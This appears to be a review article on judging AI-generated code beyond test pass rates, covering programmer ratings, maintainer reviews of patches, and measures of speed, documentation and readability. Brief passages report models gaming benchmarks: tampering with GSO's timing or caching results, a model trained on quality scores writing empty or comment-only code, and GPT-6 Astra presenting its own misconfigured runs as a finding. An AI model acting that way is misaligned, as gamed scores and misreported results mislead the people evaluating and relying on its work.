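In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) recruited 49 programmers from a large technology company to rate answers to HumanEval problems. The answers came from five models of the time, including three versions of Codex. The researchers excluded three participants who had rushed and whose judgments were worse than chance, leaving 46.

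Each participant worked through 12 problems. The screen showed the task, its tests, the reference solution and one model's answer, and the participant answered three questions on five-point scales:

- Accuracy: do the two pieces of code behave in the same way? At this stage, the participant didn't know which one a model had written.
- Value: how useful would the model's answer be as a starting point? The scale ran from "not at all useful" to "extremely useful", with "somewhat useful" in the middle.
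- Effort: how much work would it take to turn the model's answer into a correct solution?

Most answers had two raters, and the researchers averaged their scores. These are the value ratings for all 290 answers:

| | At least "somewhat useful" | Less than "somewhat useful" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 75 | 2 | 77 |
| Failed the tests | 90 | 123 | 213 |

Programmers almost always found an answer useful if it passed the tests, and they found 42% of failing answers at least somewhat useful. More than half of the useful answers (90 of 165) had failed their tests. The only fix one of them needed, for a task about counting even and odd numbers, was a call to `abs`, the Python function that removes a minus sign.

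The 42% is probably too high for HumanEval as a whole. Dibia and colleagues were interested in cases where passing the tests and resembling the reference solution didn't go together, so they chose many problems of that kind. For a third of the problems, the largest Codex model had written an answer that failed but looked a lot like the reference solution. Such answers are more likely than most failures to be worth repairing.

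The ratings for value and effort had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 means that two measures rise and fall exactly together and 0 means no such relationship. The researchers reversed the effort scale, so a high score meant little work. Value had a correlation of 0.87 with the programmers' own judgment of accuracy, but only 0.62 with passing the tests. Dibia and colleagues conclude that saving effort matters at least as much to programmers as accuracy. The 0.94 is less impressive than it looks, because the same people answered both questions in succession, and a useful starting point almost by definition needs little work.

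### Adding similarity to the test result

Dibia and colleagues wanted an automatic score that would give failing code some credit for being easy to repair. They began with edit similarity, which compares an answer's text with the reference solution:

edit similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer program)

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character, and the formula uses the smallest number of edits that would turn the answer into the reference solution. They then combined this with the test result:

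hybrid score = min(1, pass + edit similarity)

Here "pass" is 1 if the answer passes every test and 0 otherwise, and "min" takes the smaller of the two numbers in brackets. So a passing answer scores 1, however little it resembles the reference solution, and a failing answer scores its edit similarity.

With A as the reference solution, two of the four versions of `first_repeat`, A and B, score 1 because they pass every test. C crashes on an empty list. Written one way, it is 14 edits away from A, and the longer of the two programs has 235 characters, so C scores 1 − 14/235, or 0.94. D always returns None. If it consists only of A's first and last lines, it lacks 184 of A's 225 characters and scores 0.18. These scores fit the amount of repair needed well, since C needs one more check and D needs nearly the whole function.

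In the study, the hybrid score correlated with value at 0.70, compared with 0.62 for the test result and 0.48 for edit similarity. It helped mostly by identifying poor answers. Failing answers with low similarity tended to have little value, but those with high similarity ranged across the whole scale of value.

Counting characters was a weak measure of effort. Its correlation with the programmers' effort ratings was 0.48, compared with 0.62 for the plain test result. An answer that uses a different method from the reference solution may have a low similarity to it but need only one small fix. A one-character mistake can also take a long time to find. The participants could see the reference solution, which probably made the repairs look easier than they would be for a programmer working alone.

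### Fifteen patches, none ready to merge

A HumanEval answer is a short function with no surrounding project, so a reader has little to object to if it works. In August 2025, *Research Update* by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with human judgments on real projects. METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released earlier that year, attempt 18 issues from two open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. Maintainers had resolved the issues in 1.3 hours on average.

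The hidden tests came from the human fixes, and 38% of the model's attempts passed them. METR's staff then picked one attempt per issue at random and had time to review 15. They asked whether a project could merge the patch without substantial extra work, and recorded five kinds of failure:

| Failure | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core behaviour is missing or wrong | 11 (100%) | 1 (25%) |
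| The patch lacks adequate tests of its own | 10 (91%) | 4 (100%) |
| Documentation is missing or below the project's standard | 8 of 9 (89%) | 3 (75%) |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 8 (73%) | 3 (75%) |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 (64%) | 2 (50%) |

None of the 15 patches was mergeable, and every one had at least three of these failures. Problems other than those with core behaviour were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in patches that failed them. So in this small sample, the test results gave almost no indication of whether a patch had these other problems.

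One passing patch added a function that cuts up text without splitting emoji and other characters that a computer stores in several parts. It behaved the same as the maintainer's version in 26 tests that METR considered very thorough. But the code was longer than needed, repeated checks unnecessarily, and didn't use an existing function for counting these characters. Its tests, documentation and formatting were also inadequate. METR estimated that someone would need 15 minutes to get the patch ready.

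METR estimated an average of 26 minutes of repair for the four passing patches and 42 minutes for all 15, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed. Reviewers made these estimates, which METR describes as very rough, by comparing each patch with the human fix. By these estimates, some failing patches needed less work than the average passing one. For example, users of Hypothesis can give a data type a second name and register their own rule for generating examples of it. The model's patch handled the second name but ignored any registered rule, so it failed two tests. METR estimated that the repair would take 20 minutes.

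Four passing patches are too few to estimate how often passing code is mergeable. If half of all passing patches were mergeable, a random sample of four would still contain none about one time in 16. The reviewers also weren't maintainers of these projects. The projects are large and have unusually high standards for documentation and testing. The instructions may have contributed to some of the failures, because they told the model to run the project's formatting checks but didn't mention its documentation.

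### Maintainers review SWE-bench patches

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them which ones a model had written. For each patch, they either accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated its progress towards being mergeable. METR told them that the patches had passed the tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any. That made the standard lower than in the 2025 study, where all four passing patches had inadequate tests.

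METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the reference solutions, which people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. Some of the rejections probably reflect personal taste, since the maintainers thought these solutions were on average 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

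This is equivalent to the correction p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b), with the maintainers in place of the tests. It assumes that they wrongly reject 32% of good patches (b = 0.32) and never accept a bad one (a = 0). If they sometimes accept bad patches, the adjusted score is too high.

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected. Averaged over the five models, the test score was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share of patches that maintainers accepted. After the adjustment, the gap was 24.2 points. These two gaps imply the following average rates:

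| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 58% | 23% | 35 points |
| Adjusted | 58% | 34% | 24 points |

The maintainers accepted about 39% of the models' passing patches, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR says roughly half of the passing patches wouldn't be merged, even after the adjustment.

The adjusted gap is less certain than METR's margin of error suggests, because METR treats the 68% acceptance rate for human patches as exact. That rate comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could easily be as low as about 55% or as high as about 81%. The adjusted gap would then be between roughly 16 and 30 points, which is substantial even at the low end.

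The gap also varied between projects. After the adjustment, it was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so it's impossible to tell whether pytest's standards are higher or its reviewer was stricter.

### Why the maintainers rejected patches

The maintainers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch. "Core functionality" means the patch doesn't properly fix the issue, and "breaks other code" means it damages something else in the project. Both are the kind of false pass that PatchDiff and SWE-ABS look for. "Code quality" covers patches that are too verbose or don't follow the project's standards. Many of these patches resolve the issue, so better tests of behaviour wouldn't catch them.

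The balance between these reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the main change was that patches that would have failed the tests now passed, with only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Claude models.

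METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The unadjusted gap between the tests and the maintainers shrank from 34.9 percentage points to 23.8, so about a third of the original gap came from patches that were nearly ready.

Assuming that every patch the maintainers accepted was also above the 80% mark, the averages imply this breakdown for 100 patches:

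| Outcome | Patches out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 23 |
| Passed the tests and more than 80% of the way, but not accepted | 11 |
| Passed the tests but 80% of the way or less | 24 |
| Failed the tests | 42 |

The middle category would be fairly small if "passable" referred to the second row. If it meant any patch that passed the tests but wasn't mergeable, the category would be three times as large, and most of the patches in it would need considerable work.

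The choice of standard also affects estimates of how long a task a model can handle. For each model, METR estimated the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by maintainers. Both figures are imprecise because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but METR is confident that the estimate based on tests is much higher.

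METR is less sure whether the gap is growing. The models' test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than their adjusted acceptance rate, but the difference was only marginally significant. It fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that were the best available at release.

### What METR's study leaves out

Each model had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments. Human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and a model might also fix many quality problems if someone pointed them out. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models can't write mergeable patches, and it thinks better instructions would solve many of the problems.

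The maintainers also couldn't use the automated checks that normally run on every pull request, because the patches applied to old versions of the projects. They may have recognised some of the human patches, since their projects had merged them. The study covers three projects from one benchmark, and all the models ran in the same agent software.

METR counted every failing patch as rejected, which assumes that the tests produced no false fails. It checked this assumption on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's finding that at least 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks had faulty tests or descriptions. One case in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, and METR hadn't chosen the 31 patches at random. A patch can also be wrong even when the task's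 tests are unfair. METR's results were similar when it corrected for false fails at the rate it had found.

### "Useful" and "mergeable"

The programmers in 2022 were more lenient than the tests and the maintainers were stricter, mostly because the researchers asked the two groups different questions.

| | Dibia and colleagues, 2022 | METR, August 2025 | METR, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Professional programmers | METR staff | Project maintainers |
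| Task | Write one function | Resolve an issue in a large project | Resolve an issue in a large project |
| Standard | At least a somewhat useful start | Mergeable without substantial extra work | Would accept the patch |
| Passing answers that met it | 75 of 77 | 0 of 4 | About 39%, or 58% adjusted |
| Failing answers that met it | 90 of 213 | 0 of 11 | For 1 of 27 issues |

Code is a useful start if it is better than starting from nothing. The programmer expects to edit it, so a crash on an unusual input may take a minute or two to fix. A maintainer who merges a patch becomes responsible for its remaining faults, and other people will build on the code. One serious fault is therefore enough for a rejection, however good the rest of the patch is.

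The tasks also differ in how much the tests leave unchecked. A HumanEval function has to return the right results, and its tests cover most of what a reader would want from it. A patch to stdlib or Hypothesis also has to include documentation and tests, follow the project's conventions, and use its existing functions, so it can pass every hidden test and still need a lot of work.

The same patch can easily meet the first standard and fail the second. In METR's 2025 study, the passing patches needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair, for issues that had taken maintainers an average of 78 minutes. The participants in the 2022 study might well have called such patches useful. Even the failing patches, which needed about 48 minutes of repair, might have saved some time, although a programmer would also need time to read and understand the model's code.

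On a three-level scale, the reviewer's instructions therefore largely determine how many answers fall into each category. Of the `first_repeat` answers, C is a useful start but not ready to merge, because it crashes on an empty list. B passes every test, but a maintainer might send it back for being slow and undocumented. A reviewer using a programmer's standard and one using a maintainer's could easily disagree about which of the two is "passable", even if they agree on every fact about the code.

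### Which code people would rather work with

Evaluators can also ask people to choose between several answers instead of grading each one. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Szych and Schwerk (2026) did this for a complete program. Three models from 2025 each made three attempts at a university assignment to work out from DNA sequences how closely different species are related and draw their family tree. The models received 14 prompts in a fixed order and no starting code.

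Most of the programs didn't run at first, so the researchers fixed errors that were obvious from the error messages. They then ran seven tests on each program's output and chose one program per model for volunteers to review. Only ten people responded, most of them experienced IT employees. The last question was which program they would choose if they had to work on one.

| Model | Tests passed in each attempt | Tests passed by the reviewed program | Reviewers who chose it |
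|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3, 2, 5 | 5 of 7 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4, 4, 3 | 4 of 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2, 0, 3 | 2 of 7 | 6 |

The program that passed the fewest tests was the most popular with reviewers, and nobody chose the one that passed the second most. Reviewers complained that GPT-4.1's program had poor comments, a chaotic structure and hard-coded values that should have been adjustable. They were generally positive about the other two.

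The result for GPT-4.1 is clearer. Ten people choosing between two equally good programs would split six to four or more unevenly about three quarters of the time, so the preference for Claude over DeepSeek could easily be chance. Szych and Schwerk call their survey exploratory for this reason. They also planned to review each model's most successful attempt, but they used a Claude attempt that passed two tests instead of the one that passed three.

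The tests may also have been unfair. Every program failed the same two of the seven tests, and the prompts were vague about what those two required. In one prompt, models were told to give a score for "each pair of species", which didn't rule out pairing a species with itself, and some models included such pairs. Without these two tests, the reviewed programs from DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Claude would have passed five, four and two of the remaining five, so their order would not change.

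Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied preferences on a much larger scale in *SWE-IF* (earlier titled *Vibe Checker*). They suspected that people care whether code follows instructions that ordinary tests don't check. Suppose a user asks for a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers with a `for` loop. A function that calls itself instead can return the right numbers and pass every test without following the instruction.

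To measure this, the researchers wrote 30 instructions that a program can check, such as a maximum line length, a limit on the number of branches in a function, or a particular docstring format. They added these instructions to tasks from two existing benchmarks, BigCodeBench for everyday programming and LiveCodeBench for programming contests, and tested 31 models. They then compared the results with the models' ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote on models' answers. Its coding ratings draw on more than 800,000 votes.

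They combined two percentages into one score for each model:

combined score = α × I + (1 − α) × F

F is the share of the original tasks that the model solves, and I is how often it follows an instruction when the prompt adds just one. The weight α ranges from 0 (tests only) to 1 (instructions only). On the everyday tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4 had an F of 51.1% and an I of 88.8%. With α = 0.4, its combined score is 0.4 × 88.8 + 0.6 × 51.1, or about 66%.

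A weight of 0.4 best matched people's ratings on the everyday tasks. When the researchers compared only the order of the models, the best weight was 0.7. Of the two measures taken separately, following instructions predicted the order better on the everyday tasks, while passing tests predicted it better on the contest tasks, where the only goal is to solve the problem.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that people's preferences reflect a mixture of passing tests and following instructions. They report that the best mixture matched the ratings better than either measure alone, by a clear margin. It could not have done worse, because they chose the weight that fitted the ratings best and the options included 0 and 1. The study also compares whole models. The LMArena voters weren't responding to the study's 30 instructions, and a model that follows those instructions well may be better in other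 ways that voters notice. The study therefore can't show how often people would reject a particular answer that passes its tests.

Asking for better style can also make code less correct. Adding five instructions at once lowered the models' average pass rate by about 6% of its original value, although none of the instructions concerned what the code should do. Even the best model followed all five on fewer than half of the tasks.

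### Models released in 2026

No one seems to have published a maintainer review of models released in 2026, so METR's gap is unmeasured for them. It may have narrowed, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already improved on code quality. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, where maintainers wrote the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%. Scores on SWE-bench Verified have passed 95%, but the difference between the two benchmarks' scores doesn't measure the gap because their tasks differ. Merge rates for models' pull requests aren't a good substitute either, because maintainers also reject patches for reasons unrelated to the code, such as low priority.

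Recent evidence comes from people grading other kinds of work. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks that its staff do and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026) reported in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six models met that standard, not even the two that led Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Only some of these tasks involve code. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that the 11 tasks in the previous round, in October, ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment, so the overall results may understate how well they write code.

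In the October round, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the items in Epoch's rubrics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met mostly the easier items. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models' abilities.

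Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted them. They had already removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that task.

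## How are speed, documentation and readability graded?

METR's maintainers sent back many patches that passed the tests, often because of how the code was written. Programs can measure some of these problems. A timer measures speed, and static analysis can count missing docstrings or deeply nested loops. But someone who understands the code has to judge whether a comment is true or whether a variable name helps the reader.

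### Why small tests hide slow code

The simplest way to check speed is to set a time limit on each test, which the code either meets or fails. With a three-second limit, code that takes 2.9 seconds gets the same result as code that takes 0.01 seconds.

A time limit can catch slow code only if a test gives the code enough to do. Answer B, the slow version of `first_repeat`, compares each value with every value before it. On a list of n values with no repeats, it makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. These are the times for a computer that makes 100 million comparisons a second, which would be fast for Python:

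| Values in the list | Comparisons | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | less than a millionth of a second |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.005 seconds |
| 24,500 | about 300 million | 3 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | about 500 billion | 83 minutes |

With a three-second limit, B passes on any list of fewer than about 24,500 values. It may also pass on a much longer list, because it stops as soon as it finds a repeat. If the second value is the same as the first, B makes one comparison and returns. To show that B is slow, the test needs a long list with no repeats, or with the first repeat near the end.

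### Comparing speed with other people's code

A time limit can't rank answers that finish in time, so some graders compare them with code people have written. LeetCode, a site with programming practice problems, gives each accepted answer a percentile based on the running times of other accepted answers. In *GitHub Copilot*, Siroš, Singelée and Preneel (2024) used these percentiles to grade Copilot's code and concluded that it was more efficient than the average person's.

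Their published sample gives reason for caution about speed percentiles. It includes eight accepted answers that Copilot wrote to an easy problem whose lists have at most 1,000 items. The answers took between 0 and 9 milliseconds, and their percentiles ranged from 17 to 100. Two of them go through the list once in almost the same way, but one took 3 milliseconds and ranked in the 84th percentile, while the other took 4 and ranked in the 66th. A one-millisecond difference is weak evidence of which would be faster on a long list.

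*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) also reviews several benchmarks for the speed of single functions. EffiBench (2024) divides the running time of a model's code by that of a human-written reference solution, and GPT-4's code took 3.12 times as long on average. Mercury (2024) gives a passing answer more credit the higher its speed ranks among human solutions.

Short tests are a problem for these benchmarks too. In a study that Kadam cites, Le and colleagues ran 1,538 tasks from four such benchmarks 30 times each. On the benchmarks' own tests, only 6.11% of the solutions supplied as fast were significantly faster than the ordinary reference solutions.

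The running time of the same code also varies, because programs compete for the processor and memory and because processors differ. Evaluators can repeat each run and discard outliers, or count the instructions the processor executes. In one study, running time varied by 12% between runs, while instruction counts varied by only 0.03%. But instruction counts measure speed less directly, since they leave out time spent waiting for data.

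The choice of measure can change the result. Kadam tested 22 techniques for making models write faster code. All 22 beat a single ordinary answer when he measured time on EffiBench, but only nine improved the score on EvalPerf, a benchmark that counts instructions.

### Speeding up whole projects

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) collects 102 changes that expert developers made to speed up ten existing projects. The changes include faster image processing in the library Pillow and faster data handling in Pandas. The model gets the project as it stood before the change and a program that measures the project's speed. It has to make the project faster without changing its results.

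The grader runs several performance tests. For each one, it divides the time taken with the expert's change by the time taken with the model's patch, which gives a speedup s. It combines the speedups from n tests with the harmonic mean:

S = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

A patch succeeds if it passes the correctness checks and S is at least 0.95. With a single test, if the expert's version takes 10 seconds, the model's can take at most about 10.5 seconds.

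Shetty and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because it prevents one huge speedup from outweighing a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose a patch is 1,000 times faster than the expert's version on one test and ten times slower on another. The geometric mean is the square root of 1,000 × 0.1, or 10, which would make the patch ten times faster overall. The harmonic mean is about 0.2, so the patch fails.

In 2025 the best model, Claude 4, produced correct patches for 70% of the tasks but matched the experts' speed on fewer than 5%. GSO gives no credit for correct patches that are slower than the experts', though some may be much faster than the original code. According to an update from GSO (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%, and by April 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 41%.

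Some models shorten the measured time without making the program faster in ordinary use. They may store a result so that repeated runs only look it up, or interfere with the program that does the timing. GSO's leaderboard now has a second score that penalises these tricks. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) has 32 tasks adapted from scientific software and supercomputing competitions, and it separates coding agents by how large a speedup they achieve.

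### When the reference solution isn't reliably faster

A comparison with a reference solution makes sense only if that solution is faster than the original code. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checked this for GSO and two similar benchmarks, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, by running every reference solution three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine.

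| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference faster than the original in every run | Reference met the benchmark's own standard in every run | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56% |

GSO's 39 looks worse than it is because its standard requires a speedup of at least 1.2 times on every selected test, so a real improvement fails if it falls slightly short on one test. SWE-Perf's running times varied less than those of the other two benchmarks, but its problem is more serious because most of its reference solutions barely changed the speed, at least by its own cautious measure. Chen, Sun and colleagues think this may be because SWE-Perf reuses the projects' existing unit tests, which weren't written to stress the improved code.

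They also found that rankings depend heavily on how a benchmark combines its task results. Of eight models on both leaderboards, GPT-5 came seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. GSO counts each task as a success or a failure. SWE-fficiency divides the model's speedup on each task by the reference solution's, then takes the harmonic mean of these ratios. This is the number of tasks divided by the sum of the inverted ratios, so a low ratio has a large effect. A task where the model matches the reference adds 1 to the sum, a task where it achieves half the speedup adds 2, and a failed patch can add up to 1,000.

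As a result, the ten worst of the 498 tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in each model's score. When the researchers capped the amount any one task could add at 2, six of the eight models changed rank. A user who can't tolerate a severe slowdown might prefer the original rule, but its scores are a poor guide to how fast the model's code usually is.

### Documentation: present, accurate, useful

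A program can easily check whether documentation exists. It can report functions without a docstring, calculate the share of lines that are comments, and check that a docstring mentions every input. None of this establishes that the documentation is true. Here is answer D, which always returns None, with the docstring from answer A and an added example:

```python
def first_repeat(values):
    """Return the first value to appear a second time, or None.

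    >>> first_repeat([4, 7, 7, 4])
    7
    """
    return None
```

A check for missing docstrings would accept this one, although its description is false. Python's `doctest` tool would catch the mistake, because it runs the example and compares the result with the 7 on the next line. But `doctest` checks only examples, and most documentation is prose.

Documentation can be accurate but useless. "Processes the list" is true of all four answers, but a reader learns nothing from it. Chen and colleagues require a docstring to specify the code uniquely, which rules out descriptions like this one. A maintainer may also want to know why the code works as it does, and the reason may not appear in the code.

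Counting comments also rewards a model for writing more of them. Kadam describes an experiment in which a model trained only to maximise automatic quality scores learned to write empty code or nothing but comments. LLM judges can read what the comments say, but they have a similar weakness. In studies Kadam cites, adding comments to code shifted the scores of every judge tested, and judges preferred longer explanations of code while developers preferred shorter ones. The second finding is about explanations rather than docstrings, but a judge with the same preference for docstrings would overrate wordy documentation.

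### What complexity counts and static analysis measure

Cyclomatic complexity is one of the oldest automatic measures of how hard code is to follow. For a simple function, it is the number of places where the program can branch, such as an `if` or a loop, plus one. Cognitive complexity, which the software company SonarSource introduced in 2017, also penalises nesting, so an `if` inside two loops costs more than an `if` on its own. These are the counts for the four versions of `first_repeat`, with B written as one loop inside another:

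| Answer | Tests passed | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10/10 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 10/10 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 9/10 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3/10 | 1 | 0 |

Lower is better on both measures, so D scores best because it does nothing. C gets the same counts as A, although it crashes on an empty list. Renaming every variable `x1`, `x2` and so on would also leave the counts unchanged.

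Static analysis tools such as Pylint and SonarQube check code for hundreds of problems, such as unused variables, duplicated code and names that break the language's conventions. SonarQube divides the problems it finds into bugs, security vulnerabilities and "code smells", which are signs that code will be hard to maintain. It also gives each problem a severity and an estimated repair time in minutes. These tools can check whether a name is in lower case with underscores, but not whether it describes what the variable contains.

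Evidence is mixed on whether these measures match people's experience. Kadam cites a meta-analysis of about 24,000 ratings of 427 pieces of code, in which people took longer to understand code with higher cognitive complexity and found it harder. The results were inconsistent on whether they understood it correctly. In another study, of 787,562 pairs of human- and AI-written functions, complexity measures added little once the researchers accounted for code length.

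Kadam's own ratings fit the automatic measures much better. He rated 440 pieces of model-written code for readability and maintainability before looking at any automatic scores, and his ratings correlated at −0.81 with the number of maintainability issues that SonarQube reported. A second engineer's ratings correlated less strongly with his, at 0.66, so Kadam may give particular weight to the kinds of fault that SonarQube detects.

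### Human and model code under SonarQube

In *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025) used SonarQube to compare human solutions to APPS problems with code by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They ran GPT-4o with the problem alone, with sample solutions in the prompt, and after fine-tuning (extra training) on 240 solved problems. They also checked by hand whether 15 answers from each source were correct.

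| Source | Estimated repair time per issue, interview problems | Same, competition problems | Correct answers out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 7.1 minutes | 7.0 minutes | 15 |
| GPT-4o, problem only | 5.5 minutes | 6.1 minutes | 8 |
| GPT-4o, sample solutions | 6.1 minutes | 7.3 minutes | 13 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 4.7 minutes | 7.6 minutes | 7 |

The researchers conclude that GPT-4o's code had fewer bugs than the human code and that most of it needed less effort to fix. They rate the fine-tuned model's code as the cleanest, but it was correct least often. SonarQube's repair times cover only the problems its rules detect, so tidy code that solves the wrong problem counts as needing no repair.

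The paper's comparison with human code is weaker than it looks. It reports "bug rates" of 71% to 88% for human code, but these are shares of all the bugs found, since the percentages for the four sources add up to 100. A source with more programs would have a larger share even if its programs were no worse. The human code also came from programming contests and practice sites, where people have little reason to make it easy to maintain. SonarQube reported a "critical" issue in one working solution because the first line used an asterisk to import everything from a library the program never used, instead of naming specific functions.

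Fifteen answers are also too few to rank the three versions of GPT-4o with confidence. The version with sample solutions had a large advantage because its prompt apparently included human solutions to the same problem.

### Can models be made to write better code?

Kadam's review covers 628 studies from July 2021 to October 2026. Only 70 of them measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. Researchers reported an improvement in 76% of their evaluations of a technique. Correctness fell in about 7% of the evaluations, but researchers didn't report it in 28%, so the real share may be higher.

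Kadam then tested ten techniques himself, giving each the same number of calls to the model. In the baseline, best-of-four, the model writes four answers. A program discards any that fail the example tests in the prompt, then keeps the one with the fewest warnings from static analysis. In an analyser loop, the model receives up to three warnings at a time and revises its code. The program keeps a revision only if the example tests still pass and the number of warnings falls.

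These are some of the results for Claude Opus 5.5. HumanEval+ adds EvalPlus's extra tests to HumanEval. The contest problems date from after July 1, 2026. DeepSWE is Datacurve's benchmark of changes to whole projects.

| Method | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | LLM judge's rating (1–5) | HumanEval+ | New contest problems | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 21.4 | 4.30 | 96.4% | 69.8% | 75.2% |
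| Instruction to write good code, four calls | 20.0 | 4.42 | 99.1% | 68.7% | 71.8% |
| Analyser loop, four calls | 7.8 | 4.53 | 90.2% | 72.2% | 66.2% |
| Best-of-four | 15.3 | 4.73 | 98.1% | 68.0% | 71.9% |

The analyser loop removed almost two thirds of the issues, but the judge still preferred the code from best-of-four. The same was true for all four models in the main experiment. The loop is very good at removing the warnings it receives, which may be enough for a team whose standard is a clean report from the same tools. But fewer warnings are only weak evidence that the code is easier to read.

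Asking for good code in the prompt helped even less. With only one call, the instruction added 4.0 to 7.1 maintainability issues per 1,000 lines on all four models.

The effect on correctness depended on the benchmark. The analyser loop lowered Opus 5.5's score on HumanEval+ by about six points, more than chance would explain. But models have probably seen HumanEval in training, and a model that already scores 96% has little room to improve. On the new contest problems, no technique made a clear difference for any model. On DeepSWE, the loop lowered Opus 5.5's score by nine points, and three other techniques also lowered it by more than the margin of error. Checking against the example tests didn't prevent these losses.

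Kadam also compared 66 published techniques on one smaller model, Gemma 4 31B. Most did better than a single answer, but only one clearly beat the best-of-several baseline on the quality it was meant to improve. With that many comparisons, chance alone would produce about two such results. Most of the tests used single Python functions, so the techniques might do better on larger projects.

### Do these qualities come with passing tests?

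Among the thirteen current models that Kadam tested, those that solved more of the new contest problems also wrote code with fewer maintainability issues. The correlation was −0.96, although the group includes three much weaker models, which makes a strong correlation easier to get. Speed was only weakly correlated with solving contest problems, at 0.22 by instruction count and 0.15 on Mercury. On EffiBench-X, which compares running times with those of human experts, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.8%, while the much weaker Gemma 4 31B scored 62.2%.

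However, stronger models are better at optimising code when that is the task. Scores on GSO correlated at 0.95 with scores on DeepSWE. So a model may be able to make a program fast but not do so in an ordinary answer.

A pattern across models may not hold for a particular answer. In a study of C# code that Kadam cites, correctness and structural quality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.075. An evaluator who cares about readability therefore has to grade it separately, even for a model with excellent test scores.

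### When the user needs them

Some benchmarks put the quality they grade in the prompt, for example by asking for short functions or a particular naming style. Kadam points out that this measures whether the model follows instructions, rather than how it writes when the prompt doesn't mention quality. Both are useful to know, but an evaluator who marks code down for lacking something the prompt didn't ask for should have a reason to think the user needs it.

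How much speed, documentation and readability matter for `first_repeat` depends on how long the lists are and what happens to the code afterwards. If the request says that lists can contain a million values, B fails to do the job, because its user could wait 83 minutes for a result. If someone wants to check one list of 1,000 values and then delete the code, B's slowness delays them by five thousandths of a second, and they may never read the docstring. In a shared project, the same function could run on data its author never expected, and other people will have to understand it before they can change it.

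## What goes wrong when people apply a three-level rubric?

A user can't tell from the label "passable" whether code is slow, undocumented or slightly wrong, and another reviewer might have given the same code a different label. Evaluators can reduce most of these problems, though some of the remedies have drawbacks.

### One label for several faults

An evaluator who cares about both correctness and quality can use a gate, add up a weighted score, or report separate scores.

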